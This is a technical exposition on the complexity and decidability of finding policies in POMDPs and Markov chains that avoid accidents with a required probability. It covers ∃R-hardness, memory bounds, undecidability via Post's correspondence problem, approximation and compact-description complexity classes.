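In 2020, Junges and colleagues showed that deciding whether some parameter values make a Markov chain reach a target with at least, or at most, a given probability is ∃R-complete. As Jansen and colleagues point out, deciding whether a POMDP has a good enough randomised memoryless policy is therefore ∃R-complete too. The same is true for controllers with k nodes if k is written in unary.

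The inequalities above show that the problem belongs to ∃R. To show hardness, the proof builds an environment whose success probability is a given polynomial, up to shifting and scaling. Junges and colleagues use f = −2x²y + y as an example. Its negative term is a problem, since probabilities can't be negative, but it can be rewritten with factors of the form 1 − x:

−x²y = (1 − x)·x·y + (1 − x)·y + (1 − y) − 1.

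Substituting this into f, adding 2 and dividing by 8 gives

(f + 2)/8 = (2/8)·(1 − x)·x·y + (2/8)·(1 − x)·y + (2/8)·(1 − y) + (1/8)·y.

The right-hand side describes an environment much like those built from clauses. The environment first randomly selects one of the four products, with probabilities 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8, or an immediate failure with the remaining probability of 1/8. The display then shows the variables of that product one after another, and the agent answers yes or no to each. For the product (1 − x)·x·y, the agent succeeds only if it answers no, yes, yes when shown x, x, y. A memoryless agent says yes to x with the same probability both times, so its chance of success in this branch is (1 − x)·x·y.

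So f reaches at least c for some x and y between 0 and 1 exactly when some memoryless policy succeeds with probability at least (c + 2)/8. Problems of this form are ∃R-hard for polynomials of degree four in many variables. The difficulty comes from having to use the same probability more than once, not from long runs or loops, since the agent answers at most four questions in a run for these polynomials. An agent with a clock avoids this because it can answer no to the first x and yes to the second.

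### Strict thresholds, margins and few parameters

The proof of ∃R-hardness does not cover strict thresholds. In the lock example, the answer at α = 1/2 is yes if the policy only has to meet the threshold and no if it must exceed it. If a policy exceeds a strict threshold, it still does after small enough changes to its non-zero probabilities, so some policy with rational probabilities exceeds it too. Probabilities of exactly 0 must stay at 0, because even an action taken only rarely can open a path to an accident. The rational probabilities may need too many digits, though, so this argument doesn't show that the problem is in NP. Junges and colleagues proved that the strict version is NP-hard and left its exact complexity class open, and Jansen and colleagues still listed only NP-hardness in 2022.

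If the operator requires perfect safety, a policy's exact probabilities don't matter. A policy is safe with probability 1 only if none of the actions it might take can lead to Bad. The agent can then always take the same one of these actions, so if a randomised policy is safe, some deterministic policy is too. Reaching a goal with probability 1 may require randomness, as on the machine with harmless mistakes, but whether a policy does so depends only on which actions it takes with positive probability. A witness therefore only has to list these actions, and the problem is in NP.

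Allowing a small margin also restores short witnesses when the number of steps is limited. If rounding the policy's probabilities changes its action at each step with probability at most δ, it changes the safety probability over H steps by at most H·δ. For 1,000 steps and a permitted loss of 0.001, probabilities accurate to about one in a million are enough. Guess and check then works for a promise version of the problem, in which either some policy meets α or every policy falls short of α by more than the margin. Finding such a policy can still be hard. In the network example, independent sets with j and j − 1 vertices lead to clash probabilities that differ by more than 1/n² for n vertices, so the problem remains NP-hard even with margins that shrink only polynomially in n.

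The difficulty of the existence problem depends more on the number of parameters than on the number of states. For any fixed number of parameters, the existence problem for parametric Markov chains is in P, a result that Junges and colleagues credit to Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein. Eliminating the unknown x for every state leaves a single formula in the parameters, such as 9p(1 − p)/(10 − p). For a chain with 100 states and two parameters, a polynomial of degree 100 in each parameter has at most 10,201 terms. With 50 parameters, the maximum exceeds 10^100. When the number of unknowns is fixed, general algorithms can decide polynomial inequalities in polynomial time. A memoryless agent with two buttons and a display that never changes has only one parameter, even if the machine has thousands of hidden states.

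### When more memory makes the search easier

So far the agent has known its environment. Suppose instead that the designer has a list of n possible environments, with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities, and doesn't know how likely each one is. The policy must be safe enough in all of them. Checking a given policy hardly changes, since a program can evaluate it separately in each environment. But randomisation can now help even an agent with a clock and unlimited memory. If one environment requires action A and the other requires action B, a deterministic agent is certain to fail in one, while an agent that tosses a coin to choose between A and B succeeds half the time in both.

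Bovy and colleagues studied how much memory an agent needs in this setting when it sees nothing and the number of steps is limited. Their controllers have a clock and may randomise both the actions and the memory. They found that the existence problem is NP-complete if the controller has at least as many memory nodes as there are environments. If it is only required to have some fixed fraction below 1 of that number, even 99%, the problem is ∃R-complete.

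A small example shows what the memory does. The agent presses a button twice, choosing A or B each time. In environment 1, the sequence A, A is safe and all others cause an accident. In environment 2, B, B is safe half the time and all others cause an accident. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

With two nodes, the agent can choose a sequence at the start and remember its choice. If it presses A twice with probability w and B twice otherwise, its safety probabilities are w and (1 − w)/2. The lower of the two is highest at w = 1/3, where both equal 1/3. With one node, the agent can't remember what it drew for the first press, so the two presses are independent. If it presses A with probability p the first time and q the second, its safety probabilities are pq and (1 − p)(1 − q)/2. The best choice is p = q = √2 − 1, which makes both equal to 3 − 2√2, or about 0.172. The smaller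 memory lowers the best achievable safety probability and makes the best policy's probabilities irrational numbers.

The same thing happens with any number of environments. A blind agent with unlimited memory can draw a complete sequence of actions at the start and follow it. Each sequence has n safety probabilities, one per environment, and a mixture's safety probabilities are the weighted averages of these. Finding the best weights is a linear program, and because there are only n environments, some optimal solution uses at most n sequences. A witness therefore consists of n action sequences, whose weights can be computed in polynomial time. A controller with n nodes can follow this optimal policy because its memory can store which sequence it drew, and its clock tracks the position in that sequence. With n nodes, the problem is therefore the same as with unlimited memory.

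With fewer than n nodes, the agent may have to forget part of what it drew. For the first two actions, the policy's behaviour is a table giving the probability of each pair of actions. Bovy and colleagues prove that k nodes can produce a table exactly when it is a sum of k non-negative tables, in each of which the two actions are independent. A mixture of two such tables may need more than k terms, so the tables that k nodes can produce don't form a convex set, and a linear program can't describe them. With a single node, the agent at the first step and the agent at the second step are like two teammates who play against an opponent and can't share a coin toss. Finding the best strategy for such a team was already known to be ∃R-hard.

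To cover memory close to n, the number of environments, the proof encodes a system of polynomial equations as conditions on the table of action pairs, with one environment for each condition. A system with 10 variables and 20 equations needs at most 80 environments plus one for every memory node. With 7,920 nodes there are at most 8,000 environments, so the number of nodes is at least 99% of n, and the problem is still as hard as solving the equations. Adding nodes brings this ratio closer to 1, but it never reaches 1 because the other environments remain.

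The larger memory makes planning easier but requires a larger controller. In the two-environment example, one extra node replaces a nonlinear problem with a linear program and raises the safety probability from 0.172 to 1/3. With general observations, however, Bovy and colleagues show that the existence problem remains ∃R-complete even if the controller has as many nodes as there are environments. In their proof, the agent has to remember a random piece of information to avoid a penalty, which uses up the memory it would need to coordinate its other actions. Whether some larger amount of memory would bring the problem back into NP is an open question.

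## Policies with unlimited memory

In every setting so far, either the agent's memory or the number of steps was limited, and some algorithm could decide, however slowly, whether a safe policy exists. With neither limit, no algorithm can do so for every environment. Checking a given finite-state controller still takes polynomial time. Combining that check with a search over finitely many steps answers the question whenever the environment's value differs from the threshold.

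### The undecidability theorem

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem and threshold, whether some plan succeeds with probability above the threshold. They proved the same for policies in infinite-horizon POMDPs. Their result covers total reward with and without discounting, average reward, and the safety problem of avoiding a set of states.

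The proof adapts an older result about probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states and reads a string one letter at a time, moving to a random next state with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. No algorithm can decide whether some string leads to an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. This result goes back to Paz in 1971. If the letters are treated as actions, the automaton is a POMDP whose observation never changes, and a deterministic policy is just a sequence of actions. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, planning is therefore undecidable even for an agent that observes nothing, and so is the more general problem with observations.

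### Storing a long number in two states

*Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (Chatterjee, 2009) gives a direct proof for safety. It starts from Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm solves in general. Given a set of tiles, each with one string of digits on top and another below, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, has the same digits in both rows. For example, a tile with 12 on top and 1 below, followed by a tile with 1 on top and 21 below, gives 121 in both rows.

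In the environment built from such a puzzle, the agent sees nothing and has one button for each tile and another marked "done". The environment has a fixed number of states but must compare two rows of unlimited length, so it stores each row in a probability.

Suppose a machine is in hidden state 1 with probability x and otherwise in state 0. Adding the digit 3 moves it to state 1 with probability 0.3 from state 0 and 0.4 from state 1. The new probability of state 1 is

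0.3·(1 − x) + 0.4·x = 0.3 + x/10,

which is x with a 3 inserted after the decimal point. After the digits 1, 2 and 1, the machine is in state 1 with probability 0.121. The digits end up in reverse order, but that doesn't affect whether two rows are equal.

Let D be the difference between the two rows' probabilities, halved once for every tile because each press also ends the run with probability 1/2. Chatterjee combines several of these machines so that laying some tiles and then pressing "done" is safe with probability

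(1 − D² + E)/8.

Here E is a small bonus that shrinks by a fixed factor with each tile. (The original calculation omits a factor of 1/4, which a smaller bonus corrects.) Two different decimals with n digits differ by at least 10^−n, so a small enough factor keeps E at or below D² whenever the rows differ. The safety probability then exceeds 1/8 exactly when the rows match. An agent that never presses "done" is safe with probability exactly 1/8.

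Some policy therefore exceeds the threshold α = 1/8 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If it has none, the value is exactly 1/8. An algorithm for the safety problem would therefore solve every such puzzle. For the two tiles above, a factor of 1/40,000 per tile is small enough, and the solution then raises the safety probability by about 8·10^−11. Chatterjee extends the result to every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

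### Finite memory is enough for a strict threshold

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy is safe with a probability strictly above α, some finite-state controller is too. Meeting a strict threshold therefore never requires infinite memory. If it did, checking controllers would be of limited use, because nobody could write down a policy with infinite memory.

The proof uses the agent's belief, which is the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done. Bayes' rule gives the next belief from the current one, the action and the new observation. In the shutdown machine, the belief after the first press of A is 0.9 for state 2 and 0.1 for state 1.

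From some beliefs, the agent can avoid accidents with certainty. This depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are. When the agent can avoid accidents with certainty, it can do so by tracking the set of possible states, which takes a controller with at most 2^|S| nodes. A program can find the sets from which this is possible by the same repeated deletion that finds the perfectly safe states of an MDP, applied to sets of states. This also decides the existence problem at α = 1. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with omega-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) lists the safety problem there as EXP-complete, and lists the same complexity for deciding whether a policy can be safe with positive probability.

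For any policy σ with a safety probability above α, the proof builds a controller that follows σ until it reaches a belief from which safety can be guaranteed, then switches to tracking the set of possible states. If σ reaches such beliefs with probability above α, then for some finite d it does so within d steps with probability above α. The controller therefore has to remember at most d steps of history before it switches.

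This argument has a gap because it relies on a false lemma. Chakraborty and colleagues claim in the lemma that a run can't stay safe forever without reaching a belief that allows certain safety. Suppose a machine is sound or faulty with probability 1/2 each, and the agent can only wait. A sound machine never has an accident, while a faulty one has an accident with probability 1/2 at each step. After n steps without an accident, the machine is still faulty with probability 1/(2^n + 1). This probability never reaches zero, so the agent is never certain to be safe, yet the run stays safe forever with probability 1/2. The lemma's proof doesn't account for dangerous states that are possible but extremely unlikely.

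The theorem itself is true, because the controller can switch a little earlier, when its belief is nearly safe. A belief is nearly safe if some set of states has a total probability of at least 1 − ε and the controller could guarantee safety if it knew the state was in that set. After switching, the controller acts as if the state were in this set, which adds at most ε to the accident probability. For the machine that may be faulty, the belief is nearly safe for ε = 0.01 after seven quiet steps.

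It remains to show that safe runs almost always reach a nearly safe belief. Suppose the current belief is not nearly safe, and leave out every state whose probability is below ε/|S|. The omitted states have a total probability below ε, so the remaining ones can't allow certain safety. Whatever the agent does, some path then leads from one of the remaining states to an accident within 2^|S| steps. The probability of an accident during these steps is at least

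β = (ε/|S|)·p^(2^|S|),

where p is the smallest positive transition probability. The probability of surviving k such periods without reaching a nearly safe belief is therefore at most (1 − β)^k, which tends to zero. So σ reaches nearly safe beliefs with a probability at least as high as its safety probability. Since that is above α, a small enough ε and a large enough d give a controller that is also above α.

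### Trying every controller

Because finite memory is enough, a program can search for a safe policy by listing all deterministic controllers in order of their number of nodes. It checks each one by solving the equations of its Markov chain. There are finitely many controllers of each size and every check finishes, so if any policy exceeds α, the program eventually reaches a controller that does. The existence problem with a strict threshold is therefore semi-decidable. For the shutdown machine at α = 0.5, the program finds "press A once, then B" among the controllers with two nodes.

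The search is far too slow for most environments. There are (|A|·n)^(n·|Z|) controllers with n nodes. With four actions and three observations, there are 64 controllers with one node and about 2.8·10^14 with four nodes.

No computable function of the environment and threshold bounds the number of nodes in the smallest safe controller when one exists. A search through larger and larger controllers therefore has no general stopping rule, even with unlimited computing power. If such a function existed, a program could compute the bound, check every controller up to that size and answer "no" if none passed. But no program can decide in general whether a safe controller exists.

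In the tile environments, a controller that exceeds 1/8 has to lay the tiles of a solution in order, so its size depends on the solution's length, and no computable function bounds the length of the shortest solution. If the input fixes a maximum number of nodes, as in the NP-complete problems above, the search becomes finite. But if controllers can have any finite size, the answer for strict thresholds is the same as for the class of all policies, so the problem remains undecidable.

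### Ruling out every policy

In an MDP, a program can use a short certificate with one number for each state to show that no policy is safe enough. In a POMDP, it can instead examine what happens in the first few steps.

Let u_d be the highest probability any policy has of getting through the first d steps without an accident. A program can compute u_d by searching through histories, as described for limited horizons. A run that avoids accidents forever also avoids them for the first d steps, so no policy has a safety probability above u_d. If u_d is below α for some d, the answer is no.

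For the shutdown machine, u₁ = 1, because pressing A in state 1 never causes an accident. For two presses there are only a few cases:

| First two presses | Probability of no accident |
| --- | --- |
| A, A | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 |
| B first | 0 |

So u₂ = 0.9, which proves that no policy meets α = 0.95, even with unlimited memory and randomisation. The controller "press A once, then B" reaches 0.9, so the value is exactly 0.9.

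As d grows, u_d can only fall or stay the same, so it approaches a limit. If the limit could be higher than the value, this method would miss some negative answers. One might worry that for every d there is a policy that survives d steps with high probability, but that it is a different policy each time and none of them does well forever. A compactness argument rules this out:

1. For each d, take a deterministic policy σ_d that survives d steps with probability u_d.
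2. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these policies choose the same one. Keep those and discard the rest.
3. There are finitely many histories after one step, so infinitely many of the remaining policies choose the same second action after each of them. Keep those, and continue in the same way for every later step.
4. The actions selected in this way define a policy σ. For every k, it agrees over the first k steps with some σ_d where d is at least k. It therefore survives k steps with probability at least u_d, which is at least the limit.
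5. This holds for every k, so σ stays safe forever with a probability at least equal to the limit.

The last step works because the probability of never having an accident is the limit of the probabilities of surviving k steps. No policy can do better than the limit, and σ attains it, so the limit is the value. If the value is below α, some u_d is below α, and the program eventually finds it.

Published results agree. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors* (Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan) studies randomised machines that read an endless stream of events and may raise an alarm. If the events are actions and the alarm is an accident, such a monitor is an environment without observations. The paper's results imply that at a non-strict threshold the "no" answers are semi-decidable and the "yes" answers are not, and that the reverse holds at a strict threshold.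 *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that an algorithm can approximate the safety value for POMDPs in general.

One such algorithm alternates between the two searches. The best controller found so far gives a lower bound on the value, and the latest u_d gives an upper bound. Both bounds converge to the value, so the algorithm can stop when they are within a chosen distance of each other. Madani and colleagues state in their abstract that their undecidability results also apply to approximation problems, but those problems can't include approximating the safety value.

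### Only exact ties are undecidable

The two searches together settle every case except those where the value equals the threshold:

| Threshold | Value above α | Value equal to α | Value below α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | yes, proved by some controller | no, but no method can prove this in every case | no, proved by some u_d |
| Non-strict | yes, proved by some controller | yes, but no method can prove this in every case | no, proved by some u_d |

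In the tile environments, every puzzle without a solution gives a value exactly equal to the threshold. The machine that may be faulty illustrates how the upper bounds behave in such a case. Its bounds are u_d = 1/2 + 1/2^(d+1), which rule out α = 0.51 after six steps. At the strict threshold α = 1/2 the answer is also no, but the bounds never establish this because u_d always stays above 1/2. This causes no real difficulty for the machine, which has only one policy to check, but the tile environments have infinitely many.

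The theorem about finite controllers does not extend to non-strict thresholds, because a policy that meets α exactly may need infinite memory. The compactness argument shows that a best policy exists, but not that a finite controller can implement it. If a finite controller always sufficed, listing controllers would eventually confirm every "yes" and the upper bounds would eventually confirm every "no". The problem would then be decidable, which contradicts the result of Chadha and colleagues.

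An operator who accepts a small margin can always get an answer. Suppose the requirement is 0.95 and the operator would settle for 0.94. A program runs both searches and stops when it finds either a controller with a safety probability above 0.94 or an upper bound below 0.95. At least one of these must happen.

However, this may take extremely long, because computing u_d takes time exponential in d and the general bound on the necessary d is very large. The argument with β shows that u_d is within 2ε of the value once d is at least k·2^|S|, where k is large enough to make (1 − β)^k at most ε. For the shutdown machine with ε = 0.01, this bound is about 3·10^20, although two steps are enough.

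Discounted rewards follow the same pattern, but the bound on the horizon is much smaller. With a discount factor γ and rewards of size at most R, the steps after the first N change the total by at most γ^N·R/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the first 149 steps determine the value to within 0.01. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses this bound to prove that the value can be approximated and that the problem with a strict threshold is semi-decidable. The result also covers environments with uncertain transition probabilities, where a policy must do well in the worst case.

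### Why reaching a goal is different

If the agent has to reach a goal and has unlimited time, a margin no longer helps. A program can still compute the best probability of reaching the goal within d steps, which rises to the value as d grows, so the program can eventually confirm that the value is above α whenever it is. But no program can compute upper bounds that fall to the value in every environment.

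Fijalkow and colleagues trace this to a 1989 result by Condon and Lipton, which implies that no algorithm can distinguish environments with a value above 2/3 from those with a value below 1/3. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol cite a stronger version that replaces 2/3 and 1/3 with 1 − ε and ε, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. So even if an operator knows that the best chance of success is either at least 99% or at most 1%, no algorithm can always tell which.

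The compactness argument fails because a sequence of good policies can have a useless limit. In a modified shutdown machine, pressing A in state 2 does nothing, and the goal is a safe shutdown. An agent that presses A n times and then B succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1^n, so the value is 1. As n grows, these policies agree on more and more presses of A, so their limit presses A forever and never shuts the machine down. Under a safety objective, this limit would be perfect because it never causes an accident.

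No policy for this machine reaches the goal with probability 1, but policies can get as close to 1 as we like. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol report that, in general, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1, but no algorithm can decide whether the value is 1, meaning that policies can get at least arbitrarily close to probability 1.

The tile environment alone can't produce the wide gap between 1/3 and 2/3, because a solution there changes the result by less than one part in a billion. In his blog post *the unbounded power of randomness* (2009), Lipton explains that his proof with Condon extends a 1981 theorem by Freivalds. Freivalds showed that a finite automaton that can toss coins and reread its input can recognise strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, with a bounded probability of error. Without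 coins, no finite automaton can do this, because it can't count without limit. A single reading provides very little evidence, but the automaton can reread the string until the evidence is strong. An agent with unlimited time can achieve the same effect by supplying the same input repeatedly.

### Upper bounds from extra information

Some upper bounds take less computation than u_d. They come from giving the agent information it lacks in the original environment. The agent can ignore this information and follow any policy it could follow before, so its optimal value can't be lower. If this agent can't meet the threshold, no policy for the original environment can.

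The simplest version reveals the state at every step, which turns the POMDP into an MDP that a linear program can solve. For the shutdown machine this bound is 1, so it rules out nothing. A tighter version reveals only the previous state. Fijalkow and colleagues note that a classical upper bound, the fast informed bound, can be understood this way. On the shutdown machine, the agent starts in state 1 and presses A. It then learns that the machine was in state 1 before the press, which it already knew. Pressing B is now safe with probability 0.9, while pressing A again avoids an accident with probability only 0.1, so the bound is 0.9. This equals the value and rules out α = 0.95.

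Revealing the previous state can still give a loose upper bound. In the five-clause environment from the section on deterministic policies, the best policy is safe with probability 4/5. An agent that sees the previous state would learn the drawn clause after setting x₁. All five clauses contain x₂ or x₃, so the agent could still satisfy whichever one was drawn, and the bound is 1.

Another approach treats a POMDP as an MDP whose states are the agent's beliefs. There may be infinitely many beliefs, but a program can restrict the calculation to a finite grid of them. When the agent reaches a belief between grid points, the program replaces it with a nearby grid point, drawn at random so that the average draw equals the original belief. The agent observes which point was drawn. This again gives it extra information, so the result is an upper bound.

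In the shutdown machine, a belief is the probability of state 2. If the grid contains only 0 and 1, the draw reveals the state and the bound is 1. Adding the grid point 1/2 lowers the bound to 0.9. After the first press of A, the belief of 0.9 becomes 1 with probability 0.8 and 1/2 with probability 0.2. The agent then presses B, which is safe with probability 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so the bound is 0.8 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.9.

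For safety, a program can combine these methods with the search through histories. It searches d steps ahead and then scores each surviving run by the value a better-informed agent could achieve from there, whereas u_d counts every surviving run as safe. The result lies between the true value and u_d, so it also converges to the true value. For reaching a goal, no method can give upper bounds that converge to the true value in every POMDP. Fijalkow and colleagues note that PRISM and Storm compute sound bounds by discretising beliefs and cutting off the search, but that the bounds are not guaranteed to meet in general.

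Guarantees are possible for some restricted classes of POMDPs, such as the posterior-deterministic POMDPs of Fijalkow and colleagues, in which the current state, action and next observation determine the next state. For long-run average rewards, *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) identifies a class of environments without observations in which approximating the value is decidable but computing it exactly is not.

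## Environments and policies described by programs

In every setting so far, checking a controller takes time polynomial in the size of a table that lists all the environment's states. A description with variables and rules can be much smaller than this table, since n yes/no variables give 2ⁿ states. Nobody knows a general method for checking policies in time polynomial in the size of this compact description, and for some kinds of policy, checking is as hard as deciding whether a good one exists.

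### How the equations outgrow the description

Suppose a plant has n pumps, each either working or broken. Every day, each working pump breaks with its own small probability. A controller with n nodes repairs pump 1 on the first day, pump 2 on the second and so on, then starts again. An accident happens when more than half of the pumps are broken. This description needs only n probabilities and two or three rules, but the induced Markov chain has one state for each pair of a controller node and a combination of working and broken pumps.

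| Pumps | Equations | Operations for Gaussian elimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10,240 | about 10^12 |
| 20 | about 21 million | about 10^22 |
| 40 | about 4.4·10^13 | about 10^41 |

Going from 20 pumps to 40 doubles the length of the description and multiplies the number of equations by about two million. The transition table grows even faster. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, where each action tosses one coin. One sentence describes this environment, but its transition table has 10·2^20 entries, more than ten million.

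The computer does the same work however the environment is written down, but the input length against which complexity theory measures that work changes. Sometimes a shortcut reduces the work. For example, if all pumps had the same failure probability, a program could group combinations that behave alike and so have many fewer states to process. The hardness results below are evidence that no shortcut works for every description.

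### Checking a sequence of actions means counting

Littman and colleagues describe each action with one decision tree per variable, which gives the probability that the variable is true after the action. The variables in their sandcastle example are whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The fixed sequence "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.75·0.5 + 0.25·0.25 = 0.4375. A plan that digs up to three times, stopping once there is a moat, and then builds succeeds with probability 0.46875. A plan with a loop can keep trying until the castle stands, so it succeeds with probability 1.

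With such a description, a program can simulate a step quickly, even if there are 2^100 states. Computing a plan's success probability is harder because it is a sum over all the plan's possible runs, and there can be exponentially many of them.

The class PP (probabilistic polynomial time) captures this kind of problem. A problem is in PP if some randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers yes with probability above 1/2 exactly when the correct answer is yes. The standard PP-complete problem is MAJSAT, which is to decide whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. An algorithm that tests one random assignment and reports the result satisfies the definition but is useless in practice, because with 40 variables the majority may depend on a single assignment out of about a trillion.

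PP contains NP because a majority test can decide whether a formula has any satisfying assignment. Adding a new variable y to every clause makes the formula true whenever y is true, which covers exactly half of the assignments. A majority of assignments then satisfies the new formula exactly when at least one with y false does. PP is contained in PSPACE because a program can go through the assignments one at a time and keep a count.

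Littman and colleagues prove that checking a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete. It is in PP because an algorithm can simulate one run, as in the argument for PL. For hardness, they build an environment where a single action tosses a coin for every variable of a formula and reaches the goal if the formula is true. The three-clause formula from the section on deterministic policies is true in two of its eight rows, so this one-step plan succeeds with probability 1/4. In that section, a policy fixed all the variables and a check looked at one row. Here chance sets the variables, and the check has to count rows. (These theorems concern reaching a goal, but like the one for PL, the results for PP and PSPACE carry over to safety.)

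PP-hardness matters less if an estimate is good enough. About 38,000 simulated runs are enough to estimate the success probability to within 0.01, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error, regardless of the number of states. Simulation works well for a fixed sequence of actions because every run is short, but it doesn't settle cases where the true probability is very close to the threshold.

### Finding a sequence

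An action sequence no longer than the environment's description is a short witness, but checking it now takes a PP computation. NP^PP contains the problems an algorithm can solve by guessing a witness and verifying it in polynomial time, with a subroutine that answers any PP question in one step. Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a good enough sequence exists is NP^PP-complete.

Their proof introduces a problem called E-MAJSAT. The agent sets the first k variables of a formula, coins set the rest, and the question is whether some choice by the agent makes the formula true in more than half of the cases. For the three-clause formula, the agent's best chances are:

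| Variables the agent sets | Best success probability |
| --- | --- |
| none | 1/4 |
| x₁ | 1/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

The problem is ordinary satisfiability if the agent sets every variable, and MAJSAT if it sets none. If the agent sets only some, the problem combines a search over the agent's choices with a count over assignments to the remaining variables. For example, if the agent sets 50 of 100 variables, there are 2^50 candidates, and checking each one directly requires going through 2^50 assignments.

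The same reasoning applies to other kinds of plan. If checking a plan is complete for some class C, deciding whether a safe plan exists is typically complete for NP^C, which means guessing a plan and then solving a problem in C. When the states are listed explicitly, checking is in PL, and NP^PL equals NP.

### When the gap in complexity class disappears

A plan with loops can run for exponentially many steps. Suppose 40 variables hold the digits of a binary counter, the only action adds one, and an accident happens when all the digits are 1. The accident comes after about a trillion steps, so simulating even one run is slow and sampling no longer helps.

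Littman and colleagues prove that checking a plan with loops is PSPACE-complete, even when nothing is random and there is only one action. The hardness proof, like the one for PL, uses a single action that carries out one step of a computation, but the environment's variables now store a polynomial amount of memory. A plan that repeats the action reaches the goal exactly when the computation accepts. The check is in PSPACE because, although the Markov chain has exponentially many states, the method for explicit models needs only memory logarithmic in that number, which is polynomial in the length of the description.

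Deciding whether a good enough plan with loops exists is also PSPACE-complete if the plan can be no larger than the description. The problem is in PSPACE because a program can try every plan within that limit in turn, reusing the same memory. It is PSPACE-hard because the environment just described has only one action, so deciding whether a good enough plan exists is the same as checking the plan that repeats that action.

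A search can still take longer than a check. If a plan takes 100 bits to write down, trying every plan means running the check up to 2^100 times. This extra time doesn't affect whether the search problem is in PSPACE, because PSPACE limits memory but not time.

*Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) showed that deciding whether a safe plan exists is EXP-complete when the plan's size is not limited. An algorithm can write out the table of all 2ⁿ states and solve the linear program for MDPs, which takes exponential time. The Boolean circuits from the section on MDPs suggest why this is unavoidable. Each gate became a state in that construction, and a short program can describe exponentially many states, so it can represent a circuit with exponentially many gates. The natural witness, a list of actions for every state, is also exponentially long. Since the problem is EXP-complete,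 it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Littman found that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent has only polynomially many steps. The agent can react to every random event, as in the games with quantified formulas, and the state it sees can contain a record of everything that has happened.

The table compares these results with those for explicit models. Each problem is complete for the class shown, and the agent sees the state.

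| Plans allowed | Explicit: checking | Explicit: existence | Compact: checking | Compact: existence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited size, no loops | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Limited size, loops allowed | PL | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Any size, polynomially many steps | – | P | – | PSPACE |
| Any size, any number of steps | – | P | – | EXP |

(An earlier version of this work, Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (1997), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, lists existence in explicit models as P-complete for plans with loops. The later article corrects this to NP-complete for small plans.)

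Limiting a policy's size makes it harder to decide whether a safe policy exists when the model lists every state, but apparently easier when the model is compact. If the states are listed, the designer must search for a good way to group them, as in the section on MDPs. In a compact model, the best policy may be exponentially large, and the limit rules out such policies. Goldsmith and colleagues point out that deciding existence without a size limit is EXP-hard only because some environments need policies too large for any polynomial limit.

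Hiding the state changes the complexity classes only when plan size is unrestricted. For unrestricted plans with polynomially many steps, deciding whether a safe plan exists goes from PSPACE-complete to EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, as it already was for explicit models.

### A check that is harder than the existence question

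A partially ordered plan lists actions but leaves some of their order open. For the sandcastle, Littman and colleagues describe a plan with three digs and two attempts to build, where at least two digs must come before each attempt. This allows two sequences, with success probabilities of about 0.656 and 0.672. One way to score such a plan is to average the success probability over all the orderings it allows.

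A partially ordered plan can be judged by its average value over all the orders it allows. Even if the environment lists every state, deciding whether this average exceeds a threshold is PP-complete, because a short plan can allow exponentially many orders. But deciding whether any partially ordered plan has an average above the threshold is only NP-complete. If a plan's average exceeds the threshold, so does the value of at least one of its orders, and that order is itself a plan that can be checked quickly. Unless NP equals PP, checking a given plan is therefore harder here than deciding whether a good one exists, because the given plan may be written in a form that is hard to evaluate.

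### Policies that are programs

A designer can't store an action for each of 2ⁿ states, but a short program can calculate the action from the state. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* represents such a program as a Boolean circuit. Over polynomially many steps, checking a circuit policy is PP-complete, and deciding whether a good enough circuit of limited size exists is NP^PP-complete. The corresponding problems for fixed sequences of actions are complete for the same classes.

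A policy written as a program can be hard to check even in a small environment. Suppose a machine shows 40 random binary digits one after another and then offers two buttons, one safe and one fatal. This environment needs fewer than a hundred states. Suppose also that the policy stores the digits and presses the safe button if they satisfy a certain formula, and the fatal one otherwise. Its safety probability is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it requires counting those assignments. Written out as a finite-state controller, the policy could need about 2^40 nodes. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that, for POMDPs with finitely many steps and small policies of this kind, evaluation is PP-complete and finding the best policy is NP^PP-complete. If the program uses only the current observation and the states are listed, a checker can avoid this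 difficulty by running the program once for each observation, writing down the resulting table and solving the usual equations.

Some environments have no small optimal policy at all, unless widely held assumptions about complexity classes are false. The hardness of finding a policy isn't enough to show this, since even an undecidable problem can have a short answer. The proof in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* instead builds an environment where acting optimally means solving 3-SAT:

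1. Chance writes down a random formula with n variables.
2. The agent sees the formula and declares it satisfiable or unsatisfiable.
3. Chance draws a random assignment.

Declaring "unsatisfiable" always earns 2. Declaring "satisfiable" earns 2^(n+1) if the random assignment satisfies the formula and 1 otherwise. For a formula with three variables and one satisfying assignment, declaring "satisfiable" earns 7/8·1 + 1/8·16 = 2.875 on average, which is more than 2. If no assignment satisfies the formula, declaring "satisfiable" earns 1, which is less than 2. An optimal policy must therefore give the right answer for every formula.

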